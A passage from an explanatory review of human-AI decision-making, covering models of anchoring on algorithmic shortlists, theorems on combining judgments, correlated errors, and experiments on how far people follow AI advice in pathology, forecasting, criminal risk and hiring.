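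The more accurate the human and the algorithm are, the less anchoring it takes to eliminate the benefit of combining their judgments. The benefit disappears at an anchoring weight of about 0.24 when each is right 50.6 percent of the time alone, and at about 0.16 when each is right 86.7 percent of the time. This threshold keeps falling toward zero as both improve.

These thresholds are much lower than the weight of 0.9 at which someone who averaged her estimate with an algorithm's still did better than the algorithm. Alice can't average diagnoses, so her own view helps only when it is strong enough to change her choice for the better.

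### What anchoring means for the length of the list

Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five options and two equally accurate judges. They tested anchor weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with every list length from one to five, running 10 trials of 50,000 simulated decisions for each combination. In both the Mallows model and the random utility model, the pair could outperform both of its members when the anchor weight was fairly small, the list was short, or both, but it never did so at a weight of 1.

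The earlier version of the paper describes the random utility simulations in more detail. The correct option has a value of 0.5, the other four have a value of 0.1, and both judges' errors have a variance of 0.05. Calculating the probabilities for these settings gives the following results:

| Anchor weight | 1 option shown | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
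| 0 | 73.5% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.25 | 73.5% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 74.1% | 70.8% | 67.0% | 63.4% |
| 1 | 73.5% | 67.6% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 55.8% |

The human and the algorithm are each right 73.5 percent of the time when working alone. A human who judges independently gains accuracy from a list of two, three or four options. With an anchor weight of 0.25, she gains from a list of two or three, and with a weight of 0.5, only from a list of two. When she is fully anchored, each additional option makes the pair less accurate.

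The last column shows that the algorithm can do harm without removing any options. With all five on the list, Alice would be right 73.5 percent of the time if the order didn't influence her. Seeing them in the algorithm's order reduces her accuracy to 68.8 percent at a weight of only 0.25.

Anchoring does less damage here than in the three-option example. With two options on the list, the pair keeps some advantage up to a weight of about 0.54, compared with 0.22 before. The correct option stands out more clearly from the wrong ones in these simulations, so Alice gains 7.2 points instead of 2.8 when she judges independently, and it takes more anchoring to erase that gain. How much anchoring a real team can tolerate depends on how many of the algorithm's errors the human would correct if she judged independently, so neither threshold is a good guide to it.

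The short proof implies that a fully anchored pair is less accurate with a longer list. The pair's accuracy is an average over the places on the list, and each added place is less likely to hold the correct option than those already there. A longer list includes the correct option more often, but that doesn't help much if Alice can't recognize it. In the Mallows model with five options and a φ of 1 for both judges, a fully anchored pair is right 63.6 percent of the time with one option on the list, 52.8 percent with two, 48.8 percent with three and 46.8 percent with all five.

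These results suggest that designers should show fewer options if people are likely to anchor on the order, even though a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right answer. Two was the best list length in the random utility simulations at every anchor weight up to 0.5, and also for an independent Alice choosing among five options in the Mallows model. Donahue and colleagues point out that with stronger anchoring the best length may be one, which means letting the algorithm decide.

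## Which premises the impossibility needs

The short proof that a fully anchored human can't beat the algorithm uses very little of the Mallows model. It applies to any human and any algorithm that meet a few conditions, so a real team can escape the result only by breaking one of them. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Given the list, the human's choice carries no further information about the truth.
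2. The algorithm's first place is the likeliest place for the best option.
3. Options lower on the list are worth less on average.
4. The human chooses only from the list.

If only the best option has any value, as with Alice's diagnoses, premises 1 and 2 are enough for the impossibility. If a near miss also has some value, premise 3 must replace premise 2. Premise 4 describes Alice's situation, but the impossibility holds without it.

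### When the first place is not the best bet

Suppose the correct diagnosis is first on the algorithm's list for 40 percent of patients, second for 50 percent and third for the other 10 percent. A person who knows this, but nothing about the patient, can choose the second option every time and be right 50 percent of the time, which beats the algorithm's 40 percent. Her advantage comes from knowing about a fault in the algorithm, and it would disappear if the designers swapped the first two places.

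A fully anchored Alice can even benefit from such a fault without knowing about it. If an algorithm usually ranks the diagnoses 2, 1, 3, where 1 is correct, and both judges have a φ of 1, the correct diagnosis is first on the algorithm's list for 24.5 percent of patients and second for 51.1 percent. Alice believes the order, but she mistakenly picks the second diagnosis on the list 26.9 percent of the time, and these slips raise the pair's accuracy from 24.5 to 31.6 percent. The theorem of Donahue and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because their algorithm's rankings centre on the true order. The pair still falls short of complementarity, since Alice would be right 66.5 percent of the time alone.

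The algorithm's first option also has to be the most likely to be correct for every list, not just on average. Suppose the algorithm puts a common disease first for 80 of 100 patients, and this is correct for 60 of them. For the other 20 it puts a rare disease first, which is correct for 5 of them, while its second option is correct for 10. Always taking the first option gets 65 patients right. Someone who takes the second option whenever a rare disease is first gets 70 right, and she could learn to do this from the algorithm's record without examining any patients.

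### When a near miss is worth something

A driver cares how good her route is, not only whether it is the best. Suppose three routes would save her 10, 9 and 0 minutes. The algorithm ranks the best route first on half of her trips and the worst route first on the other half. The route it ranks second is the best on 40 percent of trips and the second-best on the other 60 percent. Always taking the top-ranked route saves 5 minutes on average. Always taking the second-ranked route saves 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4 minutes on average, although it is the best route less often.

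This can't happen in the Mallows model. If two options on a list trade places, the list with the better option higher has fewer inversions and is more likely. So a higher place is worth more than a lower one when averaged over all lists. A fully anchored driver therefore does worse than the algorithm, just as a fully anchored doctor does. Song and colleagues show that the Plackett–Luce model has the same property, so the argument applies to it too.

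An independent person can still benefit from a shortlist when values are graded. Song's team prove that, with any shortlist of two or more options, she does better with the algorithm than alone if she and the algorithm are equally accurate and agree on the order of all the options that have any value to her.

### Leaving the list

For an anchored person, permission to choose an unlisted option works like a longer list and lowers her accuracy further.

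Permission to choose outside the list looks more valuable for an independent Alice, because an algorithm with a φ of 1 leaves the correct diagnosis off a list of two for 9 percent of patients. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such permission with 2,751 online participants, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the image classifier that advised them was right 84.8 percent. The classifier narrowed the 16 categories to a list whose length varied by photograph. Participants had to choose from this list in one version of the task, while in the other they could also pick "Other" and name a category outside it.

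People were consistently more accurate when they had to choose from the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) attributes this to the fact that people who could choose other answers missed a correct answer on the list more often than they found one that wasn't on it. The finding may not apply to a doctor who has a positive test for an unlisted disease, since people sorting everyday photographs have no such evidence.

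### Information that the list leaves out

The impossibility depends most on the first premise, that the human's choice carries no information beyond the list. Assuming full anchoring makes this premise true, but whether it holds for real doctors is an empirical question. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test it from ordinary records.

One study examined 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals use a standard score, based on nine facts about the patient, to judge who needs admission. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts and tested how swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would change the number of errors. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to add them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping added errors in 42 and removed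 errors in 2. So when doctors admitted only one patient in a pair and only one turned out to need care, they had nearly always admitted the right one.

The same doctors' decisions were right for 55 percent of patients, against 79 percent for a rule that admits everyone who scores above 7. Much of this gap reflects the doctors' caution. They sent home only about 1 percent of the patients who needed care, while the rule would have sent home 27 percent. Still, low accuracy doesn't show that a human has nothing to add. A hospital could run the same test on patients with the same algorithmic prediction to see whether its doctors' final decisions still add information to that prediction. One weakness of this test is that admitting a patient can itself affect the outcome.

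*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the size of such a contribution as the amount by which decisions could improve if someone who already had the AI's predictions also used the human's decisions. Like the test, this measures a potential improvement, which the team may or may not achieve.

### Replacing evidence or adding to it

When anchoring is partial, whether the impossibility holds depends on how the algorithm's pull affects the information a person already has. In the anchoring formula of Donahue and colleagues, the weights on the truth and on the algorithm's order add up to 1, so giving the algorithm's order a weight of 0.5 reduces the weight on Alice's own evidence to 0.5, as if she had forgotten half of what the patient told her.

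But a person can also keep all of her own evidence and add the algorithm's to it. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and an algorithm is right 75 percent of the time. Alice learns enough about half of her patients to be right 90 percent of the time, but for the rest she is right only 55 percent of the time. If she ignores the algorithm, she averages 72.5 percent. If its recommendation sways her just enough to override weak evidence but not strong evidence, she will be right for 90 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second, or 82.5 percent overall. If it swayed her enough to override her strong evidence too, she would be right only 75 percent of the time, the same as the algorithm.

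The Mallows model needs only a small change to allow for this. If Alice's φ is 1, the probability of a ranking becomes proportional to

exp(−inversions against the truth − pull × inversions against the algorithm's order)

Her own evidence now keeps its full weight no matter how strong the pull is. The next table compares the two versions for a case with three diagnoses, a shortlist of two, and two judges who are each right 66.5 percent of the time when working alone.

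| Her evidence : the algorithm's order | Pull replaces her evidence | Pull adds to her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Her evidence only | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 3 : 1 | 66.1% | 71.3% |
| 1 : 1 | 62.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 : 3 | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| The algorithm's order only | 55.2% | 66.5% |

Values in the right-hand column can exceed 69.3 percent, the ceiling for anyone working from two finished lists. This is because Alice now takes the algorithm's order into account before she settles on a ranking, when she can still tell a close call from a clear case. In the last row of that column, the pull is so strong that she copies the algorithm.

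The finding that a little anchoring wipes out the gain depends on the assumption that the algorithm's pull displaces what the human judge knows. If the pull adds to what she knows, two equally accurate judges should get about equal weight, and only a pull beyond that counts as anchoring. Even a pull three times as strong as her own evidence would then leave the pair slightly more accurate than either member alone.

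Nobody seems to have established which version describes people better, but an experiment that counted how often people abandon correct advice could help to distinguish them. At equal weights, Alice corrects about 13 of the algorithm's errors per 100 patients in both versions, but she overrides about 17 of its correct answers if the pull replaces her evidence and only 7 if the pull adds to it.

### A much better algorithm

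Breaking the first premise makes complementarity possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the algorithm has a φ of 2 and is right 86.7 percent of the time, while Alice's φ is still 1. She judges with complete independence, ignoring the order of the two diagnoses on the list. Out of 100 patients, she corrects about 9 of the algorithm's errors and changes about 22 of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the pair is right 73.3 percent of the time.

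That is better than Alice's 66.5 percent alone, but copying the algorithm's first choice would have been even better. A hospital that protected her from all influence would score more than 13 percentage points lower than the algorithm alone. If she adds the algorithm's order to her own evidence, she gets closer to 86.7 percent the more weight she gives it, but never exceeds it, because her evidence can't justify overruling an algorithm that is right more than about 77 percent of the time.

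### What a fixed rule can guarantee

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a simple rule for combining Alice's and the algorithm's predictions, such as averaging the two probabilities or trusting whichever is surer, isn't safe even if both report honestly how sure they are.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is ill. Two judges each give a probability, and both are *calibrated*: of the patients to whom a judge gives a 40 percent chance of illness, 40 percent are ill. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. The researchers call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two judges, in any situation where both are calibrated. This requirement is much weaker than complementarity. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same judge, except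 when the other is completely certain.

A small example shows how averaging can fail. A clinic has 32 patients of three kinds:

| Patients | Condition | Alice's probability of illness | Algorithm's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 27 | ill | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Suppose Alice and the algorithm are both calibrated and assess the same 32 patients, 29 of whom are ill. Alice gives five patients a 40 percent chance of being ill, and two of them are. The algorithm gives thirty patients a 90 percent chance, and 27 of them are ill. Each judge gives the remaining patients 100 percent, and all of those are ill. Alice therefore classifies 30 patients correctly and the algorithm 29. Averaging their probabilities classifies everyone as ill, which is correct for 29. Now suppose a second clinic has the same kinds of patients,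 but Alice and the algorithm have exchanged probabilities. Over both clinics, each judge classifies 59 of 64 patients correctly. Averaging gets 58, which is worse than either judge alone, and so does trusting whichever judge is more confident.

The rule fails on the three healthy patients at each clinic. A probability of 90 percent is accurate over all the patients who receive it, but at the first clinic every patient whom the algorithm puts at 90 percent and Alice puts at 40 percent is healthy. Calibration describes each judge separately, but a rule for combining them requires information about how the two behave together.

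The exception in the theorem leaves one strategy open, in which one judge makes the decisions and the other overrules the first only when certain. In the example, following Alice unless the algorithm gives 0 or 100 percent gets 61 of the 64 patients right, more than either judge alone. The roles can also be reversed, as when a doctor overrules an algorithm's diagnosis of appendicitis because the patient no longer has an appendix. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough for a guarantee, because that figure may be far too high for the patients on whom the two judges disagree.

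A rule that fails somewhere may still work well in a given hospital, so the theorem doesn't show that complementarity is rare. Peng and colleagues identify success as possible when the judges' errors are independent, or when there is data on how often each combination of their answers and the truth occurs. The theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, such as Alice's choice among many diagnoses. It also depends on measuring performance by counting right and wrong answers. If the goal is an accurate probability, measured by squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse judge.

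### Errors in common

A human and an algorithm can make correlated errors even when the human never sees the algorithm's output. Suppose Alice and the algorithm both rely on a blood test that is misleading for 10 patients in 100. They will tend to be wrong about the same 10. Donahue and colleagues list both shared sources of information and cognitive bias as reasons for two rankings to resemble each other. Asking Alice to write down her diagnosis before she sees the algorithm's list would prevent anchoring, but both would still tend to be wrong about the patients for whom the test is misleading.

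This kind of overlap also occurs when people work without assistance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three raters were right on 62.5 percent of items by plurality vote, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, the humans would have been right and the model wrong on about 22 percent of items, but this happened on only 12.7 percent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two different models, so people were still a more useful second opinion for a model than another model was.

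Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much overlap a person can tolerate if she doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. Their forecaster estimates a number, sees an AI's estimate, and wants to combine the two in a way that guarantees augmentation, meaning a lower average squared error than she would have alone. She knows how accurate she is and how her forecasts relate to the AI's, but she knows only one thing about the AI's accuracy, which is that its forecasts rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount.

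If the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, she can always find a small weight for the AI's forecast that improves on her own. If they are positively correlated, she can do so only when

largest possible covariance of the errors < smallest possible covariance of the AI's forecast with the truth × share of the variation in the truth that her own forecast misses

Suppose the AI's forecast has a covariance of at least 0.5 with the truth. For a weak forecaster who misses 80 percent of the variation, the guarantee holds up to an error covariance of 0.4. For an expert who misses only 20 percent, it holds up to 0.1. The better the forecaster, the lower this limit. The limit exists because she doesn't know enough about the AI. If she knew exactly how both forecasts relate to the truth, she could benefit from any information in the AI's forecast that hers lacked, even if their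 errors were positively correlated.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and found positively correlated errors in both datasets. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Anchoring can't explain this, because researchers had collected the human forecasts before these models existed. Part of the correlation probably comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

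Telling the model to reason like a contrarian lowered the two correlations to 0.498 and −0.338. The second was the only negative correlation that any of the prompts produced. In that case, the combined forecast had a squared error about 6 percent lower than the best forecast based only on the human's. On ForecastBench, the reduction was less than 1 percent.

Shared information does more damage when people don't allow for it. Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the fraction of the AI's evidence that the human already has. In their model, a person who allows correctly for the overlap always does better with the AI than either would alone, though by less as the overlap grows. A person who treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence counts the shared part twice. Suppose her own evidence is as precise as her prior belief. At 45 percent overlap, she and the AI together outperform either alone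 as long as the AI's evidence is less than about 1.55 times as precise as hers. At 67 percent, they do so only if it is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise. Above 75 percent, they never do.

Making an AI more capable doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between its evidence and the doctor's. If the AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool, such as the same medical records, the fraction of its evidence that the doctor already knows stays roughly constant. That fraction falls only if the AI gains access to new kinds of evidence or the doctor spends her time on things the records don't contain.

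## How strongly people are pulled in experiments

In the models of anchoring on a shortlist, a second judge stopped helping at an anchor weight of about 0.22 under one set of assumptions and about 0.54 under another. Experiments give some idea of how far real people move toward an algorithm's advice, but most measure the whole movement, including the part the advice justifies. To isolate anchoring, researchers need to know how good the advice was and what people would have answered without it.

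### Revising an estimate

Genetic tests on a tumour can miss mutations if the sample contains too few tumour cells, so pathologists first estimate the percentage by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds per image.

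The researchers modelled each expert's second estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44), so the experts moved a little less than halfway toward the AI's estimate. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, leaving nine fewer estimates on the correct side, even though the experts' estimates became more accurate on average.

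The size of the pull is hard to judge because no group did the second round without the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice. Suppose the true figure is 40 percent and an expert says 25 the first time. Her second estimate will probably be closer to 40 even without advice, so if the AI says 42, she will seem to have moved toward it.

This effect could be large. If an expert's errors in the two rounds were unrelated, she and the AI were equally accurate, and the images varied widely, the same calculation would give the AI a weight of about one half even if she never saw its estimate. She probably misjudges the same images in similar ways both times, which would make the spurious weight smaller. But we can't tell how much of the 0.44 is real influence, and some of the 38 harmful switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

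The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. Harmful switches occurred in 19 out of 280 cases in both conditions, but their average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4). People in a hurry may rely more on advice. However, the experts' hurried first estimates were also less accurate, which would reduce the weight of those estimates in the calculation regardless of how the experts used the advice.

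Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent. They could also see which cells the AI had detected, so some of the change in their estimates may have come from checking its work. But a second look also tends to bring people closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI when it was more accurate.

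This problem is smaller in experiments where people revise their answers within minutes. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people on a university course play a city manager. In each round, they forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw advice and made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise" AI, an outside "personal" AI assistant, or a human expert, but the researchers had chosen all the numbers in advance.

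| Label on the advice | Pooled weight | 95% interval | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The two ways of calculating the weights give quite different results. Suppose someone moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 units away, and later moves 70 units toward advice that is 100 units away. Her weights are 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. The pooled method squares the distances, so the second round counts 100 times as much as the first, and the result is about 0.70. The higher pooled weights suggest that people moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their own forecast. Doing so is sensible if a large gap usually means their forecast was badly wrong.

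The experiment doesn't show that people trust enterprise AI more than a human expert. The intervals overlap heavily, the second method reverses the ranking, and every participant saw the sources in the same sequence with different forecasting tasks. When both AIs gave advice at once, their combined weight was 0.65, and people's own forecasts had the remaining 0.35.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

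People can also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in all. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Some participants could ask for the model's answer, and others had no access to AI.

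In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the time without AI, but only 6 and 3 percent of the time with AI available. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
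|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, 812 people | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of the stakes, 843 people | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer always on screen, 853 people | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from about 28 percent without the AI to 9 percent with it. People must therefore have also abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own, because the share would have stayed the same if the AI's wrong answers had only replaced "I don't know." The figures from the last experiment imply that people playing for money lost about 6.5 cents per question with the AI and less than 1 cent without it.

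With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50 percent sure. In the first of the three experiments, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When money was at stake, the average was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. People with AI therefore had good reason to answer given how sure they were, but they were too sure.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed this advice can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. Someone whose AI assistant is usually right about films might reasonably expect it to be right about these. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly when the researchers tested them. So the result shows over-reliance but not necessarily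 anchoring.

The effect of money is better evidence that people followed the advice more than they had reason to. In the two experiments where people had to ask for the AI's answer, those playing for money asked less often (on 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 rather than 5.3 in the other) and got more questions right. The advice was equally bad for both groups, so some of the people who followed it with no money at stake could presumably have done better by thinking harder.

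### Choosing among candidates

Choosing among job applicants is closer to Alice's choice from a shortlist. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five applicants to interview, for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The researchers matched the White and non-White applicants for quality, then simulated an AI whose recommendations favoured one group to varying degrees.

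Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose White and non-White applicants at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time.

The shift is very large, but it probably overstates how strongly a recommendation would pull someone who had a clear preference. If two applicants look equally good, even a weak recommendation is a reason to choose one of them, and a sensible person might follow it every time. But Wilson and colleagues also found that the biased recommendations could influence people who considered them poor or unimportant. That is closer to anchoring, because those people didn't think the advice deserved much weight.

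The AI in this experiment marked applicants as recommended without ranking them, so the results don't show how much an applicant gains from being first on a list. An experimenter could measure that by showing everyone the same options and changing only their order. The anchored Mallows model provides a formula for estimating the anchor weight from such an experiment.

Take two diagnoses that are next to each other in the true order, and let the algorithm rank them correctly for one group and the wrong way round for another, with everything else on the list in its true order. In the model, when the list is right, the log of the odds that Alice prefers the better one is φ, whatever her anchor weight. When the list is wrong, it is (1 − 2*w*)φ. Dividing the second by the first and solving for *w* gives

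*w* = ½ × (1 − log odds when the list is wrong ÷ log odds when the list is right)

For example, if people prefer the better diagnosis 80 percent of the time when the list is right and 55 percent of the time when it is wrong, the anchor weight is about 0.43.

A third group, given no order, would help show whether the algorithm's pull replaces people's own evidence or adds to it. If it replaces their evidence, a correct order doesn't help them, so the third group should also prefer the better diagnosis 80 percent of the time. If it adds to their evidence, a correct order helps as much in log odds as a wrong one hurts, and the third group should prefer the better diagnosis about 69 percent of the time.

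### Seeing the prediction first

In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo published two experiments on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In the first, online workers predicted whether 40 defendants would reoffend. Those who saw the COMPAS scores were right 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for those who didn't, a difference that chance could explain. Seeing the scores didn't make people more accurate, even though COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time.

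In the second experiment, the researchers secretly lowered each score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. Participants rated the same defendants' risk at an average of 3.88 after seeing the low scores and 5.96 after seeing the high ones. The researchers calculated an average anchoring index of about 0.57.

Only the scores differed between the groups, so the scores must have caused the difference in ratings. This is stronger evidence of influence than the weights in the pathology study. But it doesn't show that people moved too far toward the scores, because participants had no reason to suspect that the scores were false, and the genuine scores were more accurate than people's own predictions.

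In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested anchoring by varying when people saw the advice. Online workers read short descriptions of offenders, then estimated the probability that police would rearrest each one within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw a statistical tool's estimate together with the description. The other group answered first, then saw the tool's estimate and could revise. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, each person judged 40 offenders, learning the outcome for the first 14 and seeing the tool's predictions for the rest.

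Fogliato and colleagues concluded that participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions. People who answered before seeing the tool's estimate ended up significantly closer to it than people who saw it from the start, which is the reverse of what anchoring on the first number should produce. The two groups were almost equally accurate.

They report that in a similar 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that people made more accurate predictions when they committed to an answer before seeing the tool's estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also questions the conclusion that the two groups behaved alike. It calculates how well a perfectly rational person could have done in each group, and the results differ, so equal accuracy may not mean that both groups used the tool equally well.

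The procedure may have affected the result in other ways. Asking people to reconsider right after showing them a number could suggest that they should move toward it. People who saw everything at once may have paid less attention to the tool, especially since they typically spent about ten seconds on a case. The experiment is still evidence against assuming that a prediction always pulls people more strongly when they see it first.

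The pull can also depend on what the researcher measures. In the same study, participants moved their probability estimates substantially toward the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match. This might help explain why the COMPAS scores affected people's ratings of risk in one experiment without improving their yes-or-no predictions in the other. A doctor could become more worried about a diagnosis after seeing it on a list and still choose the one she already favoured.

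### When people move too little

Some evidence suggests that people resist algorithms more than they should. The radiologists studied by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, but they also ignored the overlap between those predictions and their own readings. The size of the overlap determines which mistake matters more.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on a scan that triples the odds, bringing the probability to 25 percent. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4 if it were the only evidence. If it rests on entirely different evidence from hers, the odds become 12 to 9, or 57 percent. But if half of its evidence is the same shadow, only a factor of 2 is new, and the odds become 6 to 9, or 40 percent.

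A radiologist can make two mistakes at once, treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own evidence and giving it only half weight. If she starts at 25 percent, she doubles the odds and reaches 40 percent, which is right when half the evidence overlaps. The right answer is 57 percent when none of it overlaps and 32 percent when three quarters does, so she moves too little in the first case and too far in the second. Radiologists can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still give it too much for some patients.

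Participants in the city-manager game also seemed to give the AIs' advice too little weight at times. In one set of rounds with advice from both AIs, their final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average, while the average of the two AIs' numbers would have been off by only 25.0. Participants would have done better in those rounds to ignore their own forecasts and use that average. The pathologists, too, seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

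### The size of the pull and what changes it

When people revise a number after getting advice, they typically move it about 30 to 65 percent of the way toward the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite averages of about 30 percent in general research on advice, 45 percent for algorithmic advice in experiments by Logg and colleagues, and 54 percent for family doctors estimating cancer risk with an algorithm's help. The results from the pathology experts and the city managers are in the same range.

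These figures don't show that people usually move too far toward advice, since the best weight to give it can be one half or more. The clearest evidence that people move too far is still Schultze and colleagues' finding that they move toward useless advice. It is uncertain how much of the movement toward useful advice is also involuntary. A weight of 0.44 on a number also can't be used as the anchor weight in a ranking, where averaging is impossible.

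The pull is much stronger when people have little knowledge or evidence to weigh against the advice, as with the film questions and the evenly matched job applicants. Experience seems to weaken it. On the 0-to-1 scale that Rosbach and colleagues used to measure reliance, pathologists with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than equally confident pathologists with less than five. Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt surer with its help relied on it more.

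Whether people catch a wrong suggestion also depends on how easily they can check it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. People caught 82 percent of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors they could not recognize without applying the task's rules. Difficulty did not always lead people to accept the suggestion, though. For one table that required specialist knowledge, only 21 percent accepted the AI's correct figure.

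In this experiment, people with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of its wrong figures, and so did people who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no clear difference. People may have judged every figure afresh, or their opinion of AI may have been too settled for three examples to change it. Every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made alone.

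A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent of participants had no clear effect, whereas payments for each answer about films reduced reliance on the AI. This may be because a small chance of a bonus is a weaker incentive than losing money on every mistake. It may also be because people who don't understand the rules of a task can't apply them better by trying harder.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathologists may have relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which a time limit increased anchoring on an AI's predictions. Röseler and colleagues found no such effect with ordinary anchors.

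Advice can influence people only if they look at it, and a small inconvenience may be enough to stop them. In some rounds of the city-manager game, participants had to copy a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 30 percent when it had ten. The code lengths always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the advice in the rounds that required a code.

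## Whether human-AI teams outperform their best member

A pathologist who moves halfway toward an AI's estimate may end up with an estimate that is better than both her first one and the AI's, or worse than one of them. To find out which is more common, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. The experiments yielded 370 results, because many had several versions or measures.

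### The average of 106 experiments

The experiments used different measures of performance, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

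| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

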